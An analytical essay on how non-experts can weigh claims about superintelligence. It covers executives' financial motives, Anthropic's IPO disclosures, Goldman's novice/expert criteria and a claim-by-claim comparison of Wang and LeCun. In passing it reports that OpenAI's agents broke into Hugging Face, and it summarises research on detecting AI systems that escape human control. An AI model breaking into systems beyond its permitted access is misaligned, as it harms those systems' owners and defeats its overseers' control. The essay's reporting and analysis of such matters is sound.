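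Amodei's case shows how hard it is to tell whether knowledge or commercial interest is behind a public statement. In *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (Big Technology, 2025), he said he had wanted to speak "more forcefully, more publicly" as powerful systems came closer. Investors valued Anthropic at $61 billion at the time and at about $1.5 trillion sixteen months later. Over the same period, he has learned more about the technology and his financial stake in it has grown much larger, so either could explain the change in tone.

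His share sales are another test, because an executive who privately thought the technology was overrated would have a reason to sell. Anthropic (2026) announced that existing shareholders were selling 23.6 million shares at $83 each, or just under $2 billion in total, and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) identifies the sellers as the seven founders. They therefore kept almost 99% of their holdings. However, a large sale by the founders would have frightened buyers, and companies usually bar insiders from selling more for several months after a listing, so the founders' later sales will be more informative.

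People without a current stake share some of the executives' views. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Yoshua Bengio works at a university. Neither needs to sell a model, though both have reputations to protect. They also agree with the companies only in part. Someone can believe that superintelligence may come within 20 years and still think Musk was wrong to say that the singularity had arrived.

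Some staff have also given up money, or expected to. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed this would cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares. His refusal is strong evidence that he meant what he said about the risks. But resigning can turn out to be profitable. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI because they doubted it would develop AI safely, and the company they started made them billionaires.

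A company loses sales when it withholds a model. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model after it did badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), and Altman signalled that the company would not go public while safety risks were mounting. OpenAI also paused some of its training that year. These decisions suggest real concern, but OpenAI might have made them just to avoid lawsuits, since its agents had already broken into Hugging Face. They may also be only delays, since The Paypers reported by November that OpenAI might go public in 2027.

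Concern about a model can also be sincere but mistaken. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model because it feared misuse. It released the full model nine months later, and by current standards GPT-2 can barely write a coherent page. The decision to withhold it also brought OpenAI a lot of publicity, so Vinsel's point applies here.

Other conduct counts against the companies. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. According to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Someone who believed that might be expected to devote more than 6% of that computing power to preventing it. Anthropic could answer that much safety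 research needs people more than chips, and that it would lose its influence if it fell behind less careful rivals. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety whom Albergotti quotes, thinks that the staff are sincere and that their work makes the company hypocritical.

Albergotti concludes from years of covering companies that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". The evidence supports this, at least for those two. The evidence that Musk and Altman are sincere when they talk of a singularity is weaker, because they gave up nothing by saying it.

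### What a motive can and can't discredit

Neither sincerity nor a motive to lie settles whether a person's claim is true. Alpöge announced the Riemann proof the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, so Anthropic had an obvious interest in the news. Anyone could reasonably have suspected the timing, but the Lean kernel accepted the proof.

The speaker's motive matters more when there is only the speaker's word. Suppose that a reader gives some claim about an unreleased model a 20% chance of being true. The reader thinks the company's chief executive would make the claim with a probability of 90% if it were true and 80% if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the odds after hearing it are

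$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.9}{0.8} \approx 0.28,$$

or a probability of about 22%. The statement has told the reader almost nothing. If a rival with every reason to deny the claim would confirm it with a probability of 30% if it were true and 5% if it were false, the rival's confirmation would raise the probability from 20% to 60%.

A conflict of interest can therefore make an executive's statement worthless as evidence, but the statement is evidence for the opposite only if the executive would be more likely to make it when it is false than when it is true. Many critics wrongly conclude that a claim is false because the executive would have made it anyway.

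### What Anthropic told investors

Companies choose their words more carefully when a false statement could cost them money in court, so it is useful to compare what they tell investors with what their executives say elsewhere. American law treats forecasts differently depending on where they appear. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally can't win a lawsuit over a listed company's failed forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investors can't prove the company knew the forecast was false.

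Congress excluded initial public offerings (IPOs) from this protection. The rules for a prospectus, the document that describes a new share offering, are also generally stricter. Buyers can sue over an important false statement in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. But courts are more lenient about honest opinions than about facts, and specific warnings can still help a company defend a forecast.

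During an offering, the law also restricts what a company says outside the prospectus. When Anthropic announced its confidential filing in June 2026, it said almost nothing else. In October it cited these rules in declining to answer questions for the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

Anthropic's prospectus comes close to predicting superintelligence without using the usual definition. It describes "Powerful AI" that "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains" (The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*). This AI would control robots and laboratory equipment and work for weeks with little or no human help. The definition is almost as broad as Bostrom's, but it doesn't require the AI to exceed the experts by much, and it includes no date. Amodei has given a possible date in public, however.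 Barfield quotes him as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026".

Anthropic's prospectus also describes risk more mildly than Amodei does. He has put the risk at 10% to 25%, but the prospectus says only that advanced AI "could pose" catastrophic or existential risks. Journalists called the warnings the most extreme in the history of IPOs, while Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic played the danger down. Both descriptions are fair, since the language is extreme for a prospectus but milder than Amodei's own estimate.

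The warnings are weaker evidence of what Anthropic believes than the headlines suggested. An investor can sue a company for leaving out a danger but is unlikely to sue it for including an extra one. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling list of risks. But the law doesn't fully explain Anthropic's list, since SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company xAI, went public under the same rules in June and used about 38 of 277 pages for risks, compared with 80 of 261 in Anthropic's draft.

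Anthropic is also cautious in what it promises in the prospectus, where it says it "cannot assure you" that it will achieve its purpose of benefiting humanity. In a video for investors, Amodei said AI could bring "an age of miracles" if "we do this right", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

Statements about the present deserve more weight, because a court can check them against the facts. Nolan quotes Anthropic as saying that its models write "a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research". If that were false, shareholders would have a strong case. The statement supports the direction of Anthropic's self-reported figures on AI research but not their size, because it contains no number. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as saying that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that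 Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. Investors can hardly sue if the plan fails, but Anthropic has at least told them that their money depends on its success.

Outsiders can't yet make the same comparison for OpenAI, which filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI had no plans to list before 2027. Once OpenAI publishes a prospectus, readers can check whether it mentions the singularity.

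### What "AI washing" cases cover

Regulators punish some false claims about AI, which they call "AI washing". In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had lied about using AI. In April 2025 the authorities charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, alleging that he told investors AI was completing customers' purchases when workers in the Philippines were doing it by hand.

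In both cases investigators could check what the product did. A forecast of superintelligence by 2030 is different, because it would be fraudulent only if the speaker didn't believe it or hid facts that undermined it. Musk's claim that the singularity had arrived sounds like a statement about the present, but it would be very hard to prove false because "singularity" has no agreed definition. Courts often dismiss such vague boasts as "puffery" that no reasonable investor would rely on. Musk's 2018 post that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private was specific enough for the SEC to act, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle. So if regulators ignore his post about the singularity, that won't show that they think it is true.

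### The contract that depended on AGI

For several years OpenAI and Microsoft had a financial stake in the definition of AGI. Under their original partnership, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology covered only what OpenAI built before reaching AGI, and OpenAI's board decided when that was. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial test: whether OpenAI had systems that could earn about $100 billion in profits. Because this test depends on profits, a company might pass it with excellent office software and fail it with a superintelligence that it gave away.

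The companies changed these terms in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI before then. Some of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft still depended on the panel's decision until April 2026, when the companies removed that condition. The payments now run until 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever OpenAI's technology achieves. Greg Brockman's statement welcoming journalists to "the AGI era" in September 2026 therefore had no effect on what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

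### What sceptics stand to gain

Sceptics also have commercial interests, though usually much smaller ones. Yann LeCun left Meta to start AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models. The company is more attractive to investors who agree with him that language models are a dead end. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who argue that talk of conscious machines is a way of promoting AI products, wrote a book called *The AI Con*. Marcus writes a newsletter whose readers expect him to find fault with AI companies. These interests don't refute the sceptics' arguments, just as Amodei's shares don't refute his.

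It isn't always obvious which public statements serve a speaker's commercial interests. Jensen Huang called talk of the singularity "made up" while he was running Nvidia, which sells the chips for the AI boom. He had good commercial reasons to want people impressed by AI but not afraid of it. Excitement about AI can help Nvidia sell chips, but frightened governments may restrict those sales, and Huang had already rebuked Amodei for supporting export controls on chips to China.

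A bet can give both sides a reason to be accurate. Marcus said there wasn't "a chance in hell" that Anthropic would meet its financial projections. Mowshowitz replied that he would bet against anyone who believed that, at odds reflecting that confidence. Marcus would lose far more by being wrong in such a bet than by being wrong in his newsletter.

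## Criteria for judging an expert's statement

Someone who can't follow the technical arguments may still have to decide whether to trust Alexandr Wang, who says superintelligence is arriving, or Yann LeCun, who says language models won't even reach human level. Both have money at stake, so comparing their motives doesn't settle much. Philosophers call this choice the novice/expert problem. The usual starting point is *Experts* (2001), in which the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks whether people can have good reasons to trust one expert over another without becoming experts themselves. He thinks they can, though it is often hard, and discusses five kinds of evidence that might help.

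### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman starts with the experts' arguments. He calls a statement esoteric if only people in the field can check it, and exoteric if anyone can. An example of an esoteric statement is a claim about how a new training method affects a model's memory. Anyone can check that proving one theorem isn't the same as doing virtually every cognitive task, so that statement is exoteric. Most premises in an expert's argument tend to be esoteric, so novices can seldom judge the argument itself, but they can watch how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never rebuts any, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters give them on any subject.

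A novice can also count how many other experts agree with each side, or look at credentials. Goldman treats credentials as another kind of agreement, since the people who award a degree confirm that its holder has mastered what they consider basic.

Another criterion is whether the expert has interests or biases that could affect the statement. If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, it makes sense to believe the other. Interests can also distort honest opinions. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of the gap may exist because companies backed more promising drugs. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, for example because everyone in it exaggerates to win funding.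 Comparing the field's experts with each other won't reveal such a bias.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence. Novices can check some predictions that they couldn't have made themselves. When Goldman was writing, only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe can see whether it happens. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't.

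*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), however, denies that novices can reliably reach a better justified view in this way. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as everyone else. Both arguments are good reasons to put less effort into ranking experts and more into finding out how much of a statement has to be taken on trust.

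### Walton's questions and Kahneman and Klein's conditions

Douglas Walton, a philosopher who studied everyday argument, considered "an expert says so" a reasonable but provisional argument. It no longer holds when someone asks a critical question and gets no good answer. He proposed six such questions: how credible the person is as an expert, whether the claim is in their field, what exactly they said, whether they are personally trustworthy, whether other experts agree, and what evidence they have.

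Most of these criteria overlap with Goldman's, but what exactly the person said deserves more attention than it gets. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, the core of Wang's argument is that the Riemann proof "marks the definitive arrival of superintelligence". That claim is Musk's. Wang wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and then listed what is still missing.

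Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for expertise, a regular environment and long practice with quick, clear feedback, matter most when an expert offers a judgement without an argument. If either is missing, the expert's confidence is not evidence that the judgement is right, because people feel just as sure when they have learned nothing. Kahneman and Klein also found that the same professional can have good intuitions about one task and bad ones about another. A researcher who has watched hundreds of training runs, and quickly learned how each one turned out, can probably be trusted when she has a bad feeling about the next. Her intuition about whether superintelligence will arrive by 2035 does not deserve the same trust, because nobody has had practice at predicting its arrival.

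### Which criteria work badly for superintelligence

Track record is the hardest criterion to apply to forecasts of superintelligence. Goldman's method relies on predictions that anyone can eventually check, but a forecast of superintelligence can be checked this way only if it comes true. Even then, people might disagree about whether it had. Musk thinks it already has, and LeCun mocked him for it. Experts do have track records on easier questions, such as benchmark scores, but these have so far been of little help in judging who is right in the long run.

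Credentials can't settle the question either. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for the same line of work. Hinton and Bengio now warn that superintelligence could come soon enough to need urgent precautions, while LeCun thinks the industry is taking the wrong approach. The award shows that all three understand neural networks, but not which of them is right about a machine that nobody has built.

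Performance in debate is also a poor guide, because much of the argument about superintelligence takes place in short posts and on podcasts, where polish counts for a lot. Conflicts of interest are easy enough to find, but nearly everyone with inside knowledge has them, so they help a reader decide how much to discount a statement much more than which of two speakers to believe.

Laypeople can judge the arguments here better than Goldman expected, because much of the case for superintelligence is exoteric, or understandable without specialist knowledge. Anyone can ask whether a conclusion follows, whether a speaker has shifted from "possible" to "soon" without saying so, or what "superintelligence" means in a given sentence. The sensible first step is therefore to split a statement into separate claims and see which of them require trust in the speaker.

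### When agreement adds nothing

Goldman uses probability to show why a large number of concurring experts can be worth no more than one. Let $H$ be some hypothesis, for example that superintelligence will arrive within ten years. When expert $X$ asserts $H$, a listener should multiply the odds of $H$ by the probability that $X$ would say so if it were true, divided by the probability that $X$ would say so if it were false. If $Y$ then agrees, the listener should multiply the odds again, by

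$$\frac{P(Y \text{ agrees} \mid X \text{ asserts } H,\ H \text{ true})}{P(Y \text{ agrees} \mid X \text{ asserts } H,\ H \text{ false})}.$$

Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A follower is certain to agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so both probabilities are 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. This is true even if the followers hold all the same opinions as the guru and are therefore exactly as reliable. Agreement from $Y$ also adds no evidence if $Y$ has a 40% chance of repeating any opinion of $X$'s, whether it is true or false.

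Suppose that a listener starts with even odds, and that $X$ is twice as likely to assert $H$ when it is true.

| Who agrees with $X$ | Probability of $H$ afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 67% |
| A follower of $X$ | 67% |
| Someone who would agree 90% of the time if $H$ were true and 80% if it were false | 69% |
| An independent expert as good as $X$ | 80% |

$Y$'s agreement with $X$ is valuable to the extent that $Y$ would have noticed a mistake. $Y$ might have run separate experiments, or checked $X$'s reasons and found no errors. Goldman therefore rejects simply counting how many people agree. He says that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, this would not be a reason to believe them, partly because he thinks creationists depend more on the opinions of a few leaders.

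Agreement is the strongest evidence when it comes from someone who was expected to disagree. If Yann LeCun, who doubts that language models can reach superintelligence, announced that they would, that should change a listener's mind more than ten further announcements from people who run AI labs.

### What people go by in practice

The criteria above are advice, and there is less evidence about how people actually judge AI experts. The existing evidence suggests that they often use other criteria. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, used a national panel of American adults to compare views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general between 2023 and 2025. It measured whether people see scientists as credible, prudent, unbiased, ready to correct their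 errors, and beneficial. Respondents rated AI scientists lowest of the three groups, mainly because of one element of prudence, the belief that AI science is having unintended consequences. Political ideology and media habits predicted views of AI much less well than views of climate science or of science in general.

These ratings weren't designed to test belief in forecasts, so they don't show that the public disbelieves forecasts of superintelligence. Prudence and benefit concern what a science does to people, and someone might consider AI researchers reckless because she believes what they say about AI's power. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Annenberg survey finds public perceptions of scientists credibility slips*, the ratings predict whether people support spending more money on science.

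Professional investigators pay more attention to a source's interests. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners about detecting AI systems that escape human control. The interviewees included people who use public sources to investigate cyberattacks, arms proliferation and human rights abuses. They were unusually consistent in saying that investigators should treat AI companies as interested parties. One said that dramatic stories, whether of great ability or of systems "going rogue", may reflect investor relations as much as actual events. An example was Moltbook, a social network supposedly for AI agents. Later analysis suggested that people were running or directing many of its accounts.

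Bollinger and colleagues extend this to safety reports, which can be accurate and still serve as marketing. They recommend treating an unverified report as a lead and looking for technical evidence from outside the company. Their interviewees were discussing reports of what AI systems have done, for which such evidence can exist. A forecast may contain nothing that can be corroborated yet, so an investigator applying the same caution has less evidence to work with.

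The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, put an asterisk beside each reference that an AI company had published and each preprint for which at least half of the authors worked at such companies. Readers can then see how much of a passage rests on the industry's own work, and the report doesn't have to exclude that work.

Many journalists judge experts by their credentials. The Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) says that LeCun's criticisms "carry weight" and then describes his university post and his Turing Award. CzechCrunch's *Atomová bomba je proti tomu domácí úkol* makes the same remark about Wang and then mentions his birth in Los Alamos, where both his parents worked as physicists at the national laboratory. His birthplace and his parents' jobs are poor reasons to believe him about AI. Fewer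 journalists checked the claims they could have checked. In *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, Giella (2026) wrote on 23 November that nobody had checked the Riemann proof, two days after the Lean community announced that it had.

A paper by the Reuters Institute (2026) offers journalists a better way to judge experts' claims than counting how many experts agree. Its chapter on conflicts between experts covers cases where relying on consensus fails and lists questions that every journalist should ask.

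Politicians and commentators who reacted to Wang's post mostly counted warnings. The commentator Megyn Kelly mentioned Anthropic, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, and Musk, and asked how many more people would have to speak up, as Fortune reported. Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress, asked much the same about engineers and scientists at the leading companies. But Kelly's examples all have roots in OpenAI, which Musk co-founded and where Anthropic's founders used to work. They have since become fierce rivals and learned different things, so their agreement is some evidence, but weaker evidence than three independent discoveries of the same danger would be. Wang himself acknowledged the next day that leaders of other labs had already said much of what he said (ETV Bharat reproduces the post).

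Xataka describes other readers who considered only the author's interests and saw the post simply as the story that Meta's head of superintelligence has to sell. The article ends by jokingly hoping that superintelligence might manage to add four and four correctly three times in a row, a criticism better suited to the chatbots of 2023.

### Wang's post, claim by claim

"Superintelligence is arriving" is a long post, and only some of it is about feasibility. TheWrap and Raj quote most of the important sentences.

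| What Wang says | Which of the four claims it belongs to | What he offers in support |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence "is arriving" | A forecast, without a date | The Riemann proof |
| What models still lack is know-how, plumbing and experimentation, not intelligence | Known methods lead there | The proof, and what happened after 2024 |
| Models will be intelligent enough to automate all AI research | Known methods lead there | AI research is less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis |
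| AI will probably vastly outperform the best humans in nearly every field | A forecast, without a date | The two claims above |
| People could hardly control a system 1,000 times as capable as they are | None | He finds the opposite hard to imagine |
| Superintelligence is not inevitable | None, since it concerns what people should choose | The industry could act differently |

He takes for granted that superintelligence is possible, and he doesn't say that it is already here.

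Wang's evidence is better than his critics acknowledge. The Riemann proof is sound, and he also cites a precedent from December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 began to solve the hardest problems in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high school students. Wang says those problems demand far more intellectual ability than most engineers and business people need at work, so a lack of raw intelligence no longer held models back. Over the next two years, companies supplied the missing knowledge and tools, and models became good at coding, cybersecurity and acting as agents. He expects similar progress in harder fields to follow the Riemann proof.

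This precedent is exoteric, because anyone can look up what models could do in 2024 and what they can do now. But it is a single case, and in coding and cybersecurity, as in mathematics, a computer can often check the result.

The precedent also weakens Wang's own conclusion. If o3 was already intelligent enough for ordinary office work in 2024, then some of the richest companies have spent two years on the remaining details without making AI better than people at most of that work. Know-how and plumbing must then be very large obstacles. Wang may be right that they don't reflect a lack of intelligence, but still be wrong that little work remains before superintelligence.

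Wang has real knowledge of some of this. He founded Scale AI, which supplies companies with data for training models, and he now runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, so he should know better than almost anyone how fast a model picks up a new field when experts supply the data. A few figures on this from Meta's unreleased models would have been the most valuable thing in the post, but the published quotations contain none. He knows only what everybody else knows about the proof, because a competitor's model helped to produce it. CzechCrunch points out that he doesn't name Alpöge or mention that Anthropic's model did the decisive work.

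As head of Meta Superintelligence Labs, he has an obvious reason to say that superintelligence is close. Fortune reports that Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI when it hired him, that it expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, and that Mark Zuckerberg told investors in January to expect a big year for "personal superintelligence". Meta's models trail those of its rivals, as Hindustan Times notes, so it is convenient for Meta if the gaps he lists mostly take money and effort to close. The first gap, domain-specific know-how, is close to what Scale AI sells. He may have put it first out of bias, or because it is the part of the problem he understands best.

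People who criticise their own side usually deserve extra attention, but only if doing so goes against their interests. Wang criticises his own industry, but what he says is close to Meta's policy. He complains of "lazy thinking" among people who regard superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe, and he says society should not accept a "handover" to AI. According to CzechCrunch, he doesn't say what the labs should change or what Meta will do. In his follow-up post he praised Meta for delaying its Muse model by months, and Zuckerberg for asking all labs to use most of their computing power for customers instead of for self-improving AI. Such a rule would hurt Meta less than the companies ahead of it. Giella reports that Zuckerberg had also published an essay in August that promised superintelligence for everyone and found it "surprising" how full of doom other developers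 were.

But the post also led Ansari to call for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, neither of which Meta wants. Wang may not have foreseen that reaction, but a pure advertisement would probably have left out the part about losing control.

Wang names no date for superintelligence or for automated AI research, and says only that the coming year will have great consequences. Without a date, his forecast can't be proved wrong. His own precedent suggests one. If it took two years to get from AIME problems to useful agents, the Riemann proof should lead to something comparable in other fields by about the end of 2028, though Wang hasn't committed himself to this.

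Wang's claim about the gaps is easier to test. Someone could give a model the tools, background knowledge and a generous budget in a field where results can't be checked automatically, and see whether it still fails. When Kirgis and colleagues did roughly this with AI research, the agents gave up on ambitious ideas too early, which looks more like poor judgement than inadequate tools. They used an older model than the one behind the proof, so the test is worth repeating with a newer one. But Wang would have to say beforehand whether judgement counts as intelligence or know-how, because otherwise he could attribute every failure to a lack of know-how.

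Little of Wang's argument depends on trusting him, because the proof and the progress since 2024 are public. The exception is his assurance that the remaining gaps are minor, and he offers no evidence for it that others lack.

### LeCun's statement, by the same steps

LeCun's view is also several claims, and he has put it differently on different occasions in 2026.

| When | What he said | What it would rule out |
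|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Language models are "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all" | That known methods are enough |
| June | Better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way" | Only early dates |
| June | No "country of geniuses in a data center next year" | Very advanced AI in 2027 |
| 22 November | Today's AI would be "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" | That superintelligence has arrived |
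| Late November | Training on text alone will never reach the human level | One way of training |

The first of these comes from Wired, as reported in The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. Both June remarks are in the Observer, and they show why Walton's question about exact wording matters. If language models are merely slow, they are not the dead end that LeCun described to the Financial Times in January (Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry* (2026)). But only the words about slowness are quoted directly, and the reporter may have compressed a longer answer, so it would be unfair to call this a change of mind.

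In the table, no expert denies that superintelligence is possible. LeCun hopes that his own method, building systems that learn to predict the physical world, will lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence".

LeCun made his main argument in Seoul in October, as reported in IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He said that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, whose sequences are predictable, but that most information in the real world is much harder to predict. This argument explains the Riemann proof about as well as Wang's account does, and it explains the lack of capable household robots better. After the proof, LeCun added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. In replies collected in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), one reader objected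 that the 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours has had 17 years of training, and another that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. The second reply misses LeCun's point, which was about cars that can drive in all conditions. LeCun would accept the first, since he thinks language models lack those 17 years of seeing and moving.

For the claim about text he has a calculation. IT之家 mentions that he used a simple one in an interview in late November, and the version he has often given in public goes roughly as follows. A large language model trains on about $10^{14}$ bytes of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes per second, the child has already received

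$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^6 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14}$$

bytes through the eyes alone. So a small child has seen as much data as the model has read, and of a kind that text doesn't contain.

LeCun's arithmetic is right, but it proves less than it seems to. Most of what the eye receives repeats what it received a moment earlier, so bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Children who are blind from birth miss all of this data and still grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else. The companies LeCun criticises also no longer train on text alone. They use images and reinforcement learning too, so his narrowest claim could be true and have no bearing on the systems people are building.

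LeCun knows far more than Wang about how neural networks learn. He helped to invent the convolutional networks behind modern image recognition, and he set up Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013. He has also been right against the majority before. *He's been right about AI for 40 years* (Bobrowsky, 2025) recounts that he struggled to find a thesis adviser in the 1980s because nobody else was working on machine learning. This record adds to his credibility, but less than it seems to, because newspapers rarely profile dissenters who turned out to be wrong.

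His record on language models is worse. In 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, models could correctly answer whether the object would move. He might reply that they had learned to talk about tables without understanding them, but then he predicted a failure that nobody could observe.

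His stake is large as well. AMI Labs, where he is executive chairman, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, the largest seed round in European history according to the Observer. If language models reached the human level next year, few people would need another route. But he was already making the same argument at Meta, which was spending heavily on language models, and this suggests that he started the company because of his view. LeCun is not a neutral judge of Wang's opinions, though. He told the Financial Times that staying at Meta had become politically difficult because the people hired for its superintelligence project, who came with Wang, were entirely focused on language models.

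He also makes concessions that don't help him raise money. He says language models are becoming "really good at generating code" and will probably have many more uses. Listeners can give these remarks more weight than his criticisms, just as an admission from Wang that Meta's models have limits would deserve more weight than his enthusiasm.

The evidence that would refute LeCun depends on what he means by a language model. Suppose a company adds video, robots and long-term memory to a system like Claude, and the result reaches the human level. Wang could say that known methods were enough, while LeCun could say that the company had built a world model. To prevent this dispute, LeCun would have to name in advance the part he thinks is missing. A fair test might be whether a system that still learns mostly by predicting text and by reinforcement learning can outperform good professionals at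 every mainly non-physical job. If it could, LeCun would be wrong in the sense that matters for superintelligence, even if the system couldn't drive a car.

Without a test of that kind, a single success could refute LeCun's "never", but no number of failures could prove it, since a better language model might still succeed. Wang's "arriving" has the opposite defect, because it can be proved right at any time but never wrong. LeCun's least quoted remark, that there will be no country of geniuses in a data center next year, is his most useful because it has a deadline. He said it in June 2026, so readers can check it at the end of 2027, provided somebody defines "country of geniuses" before then.
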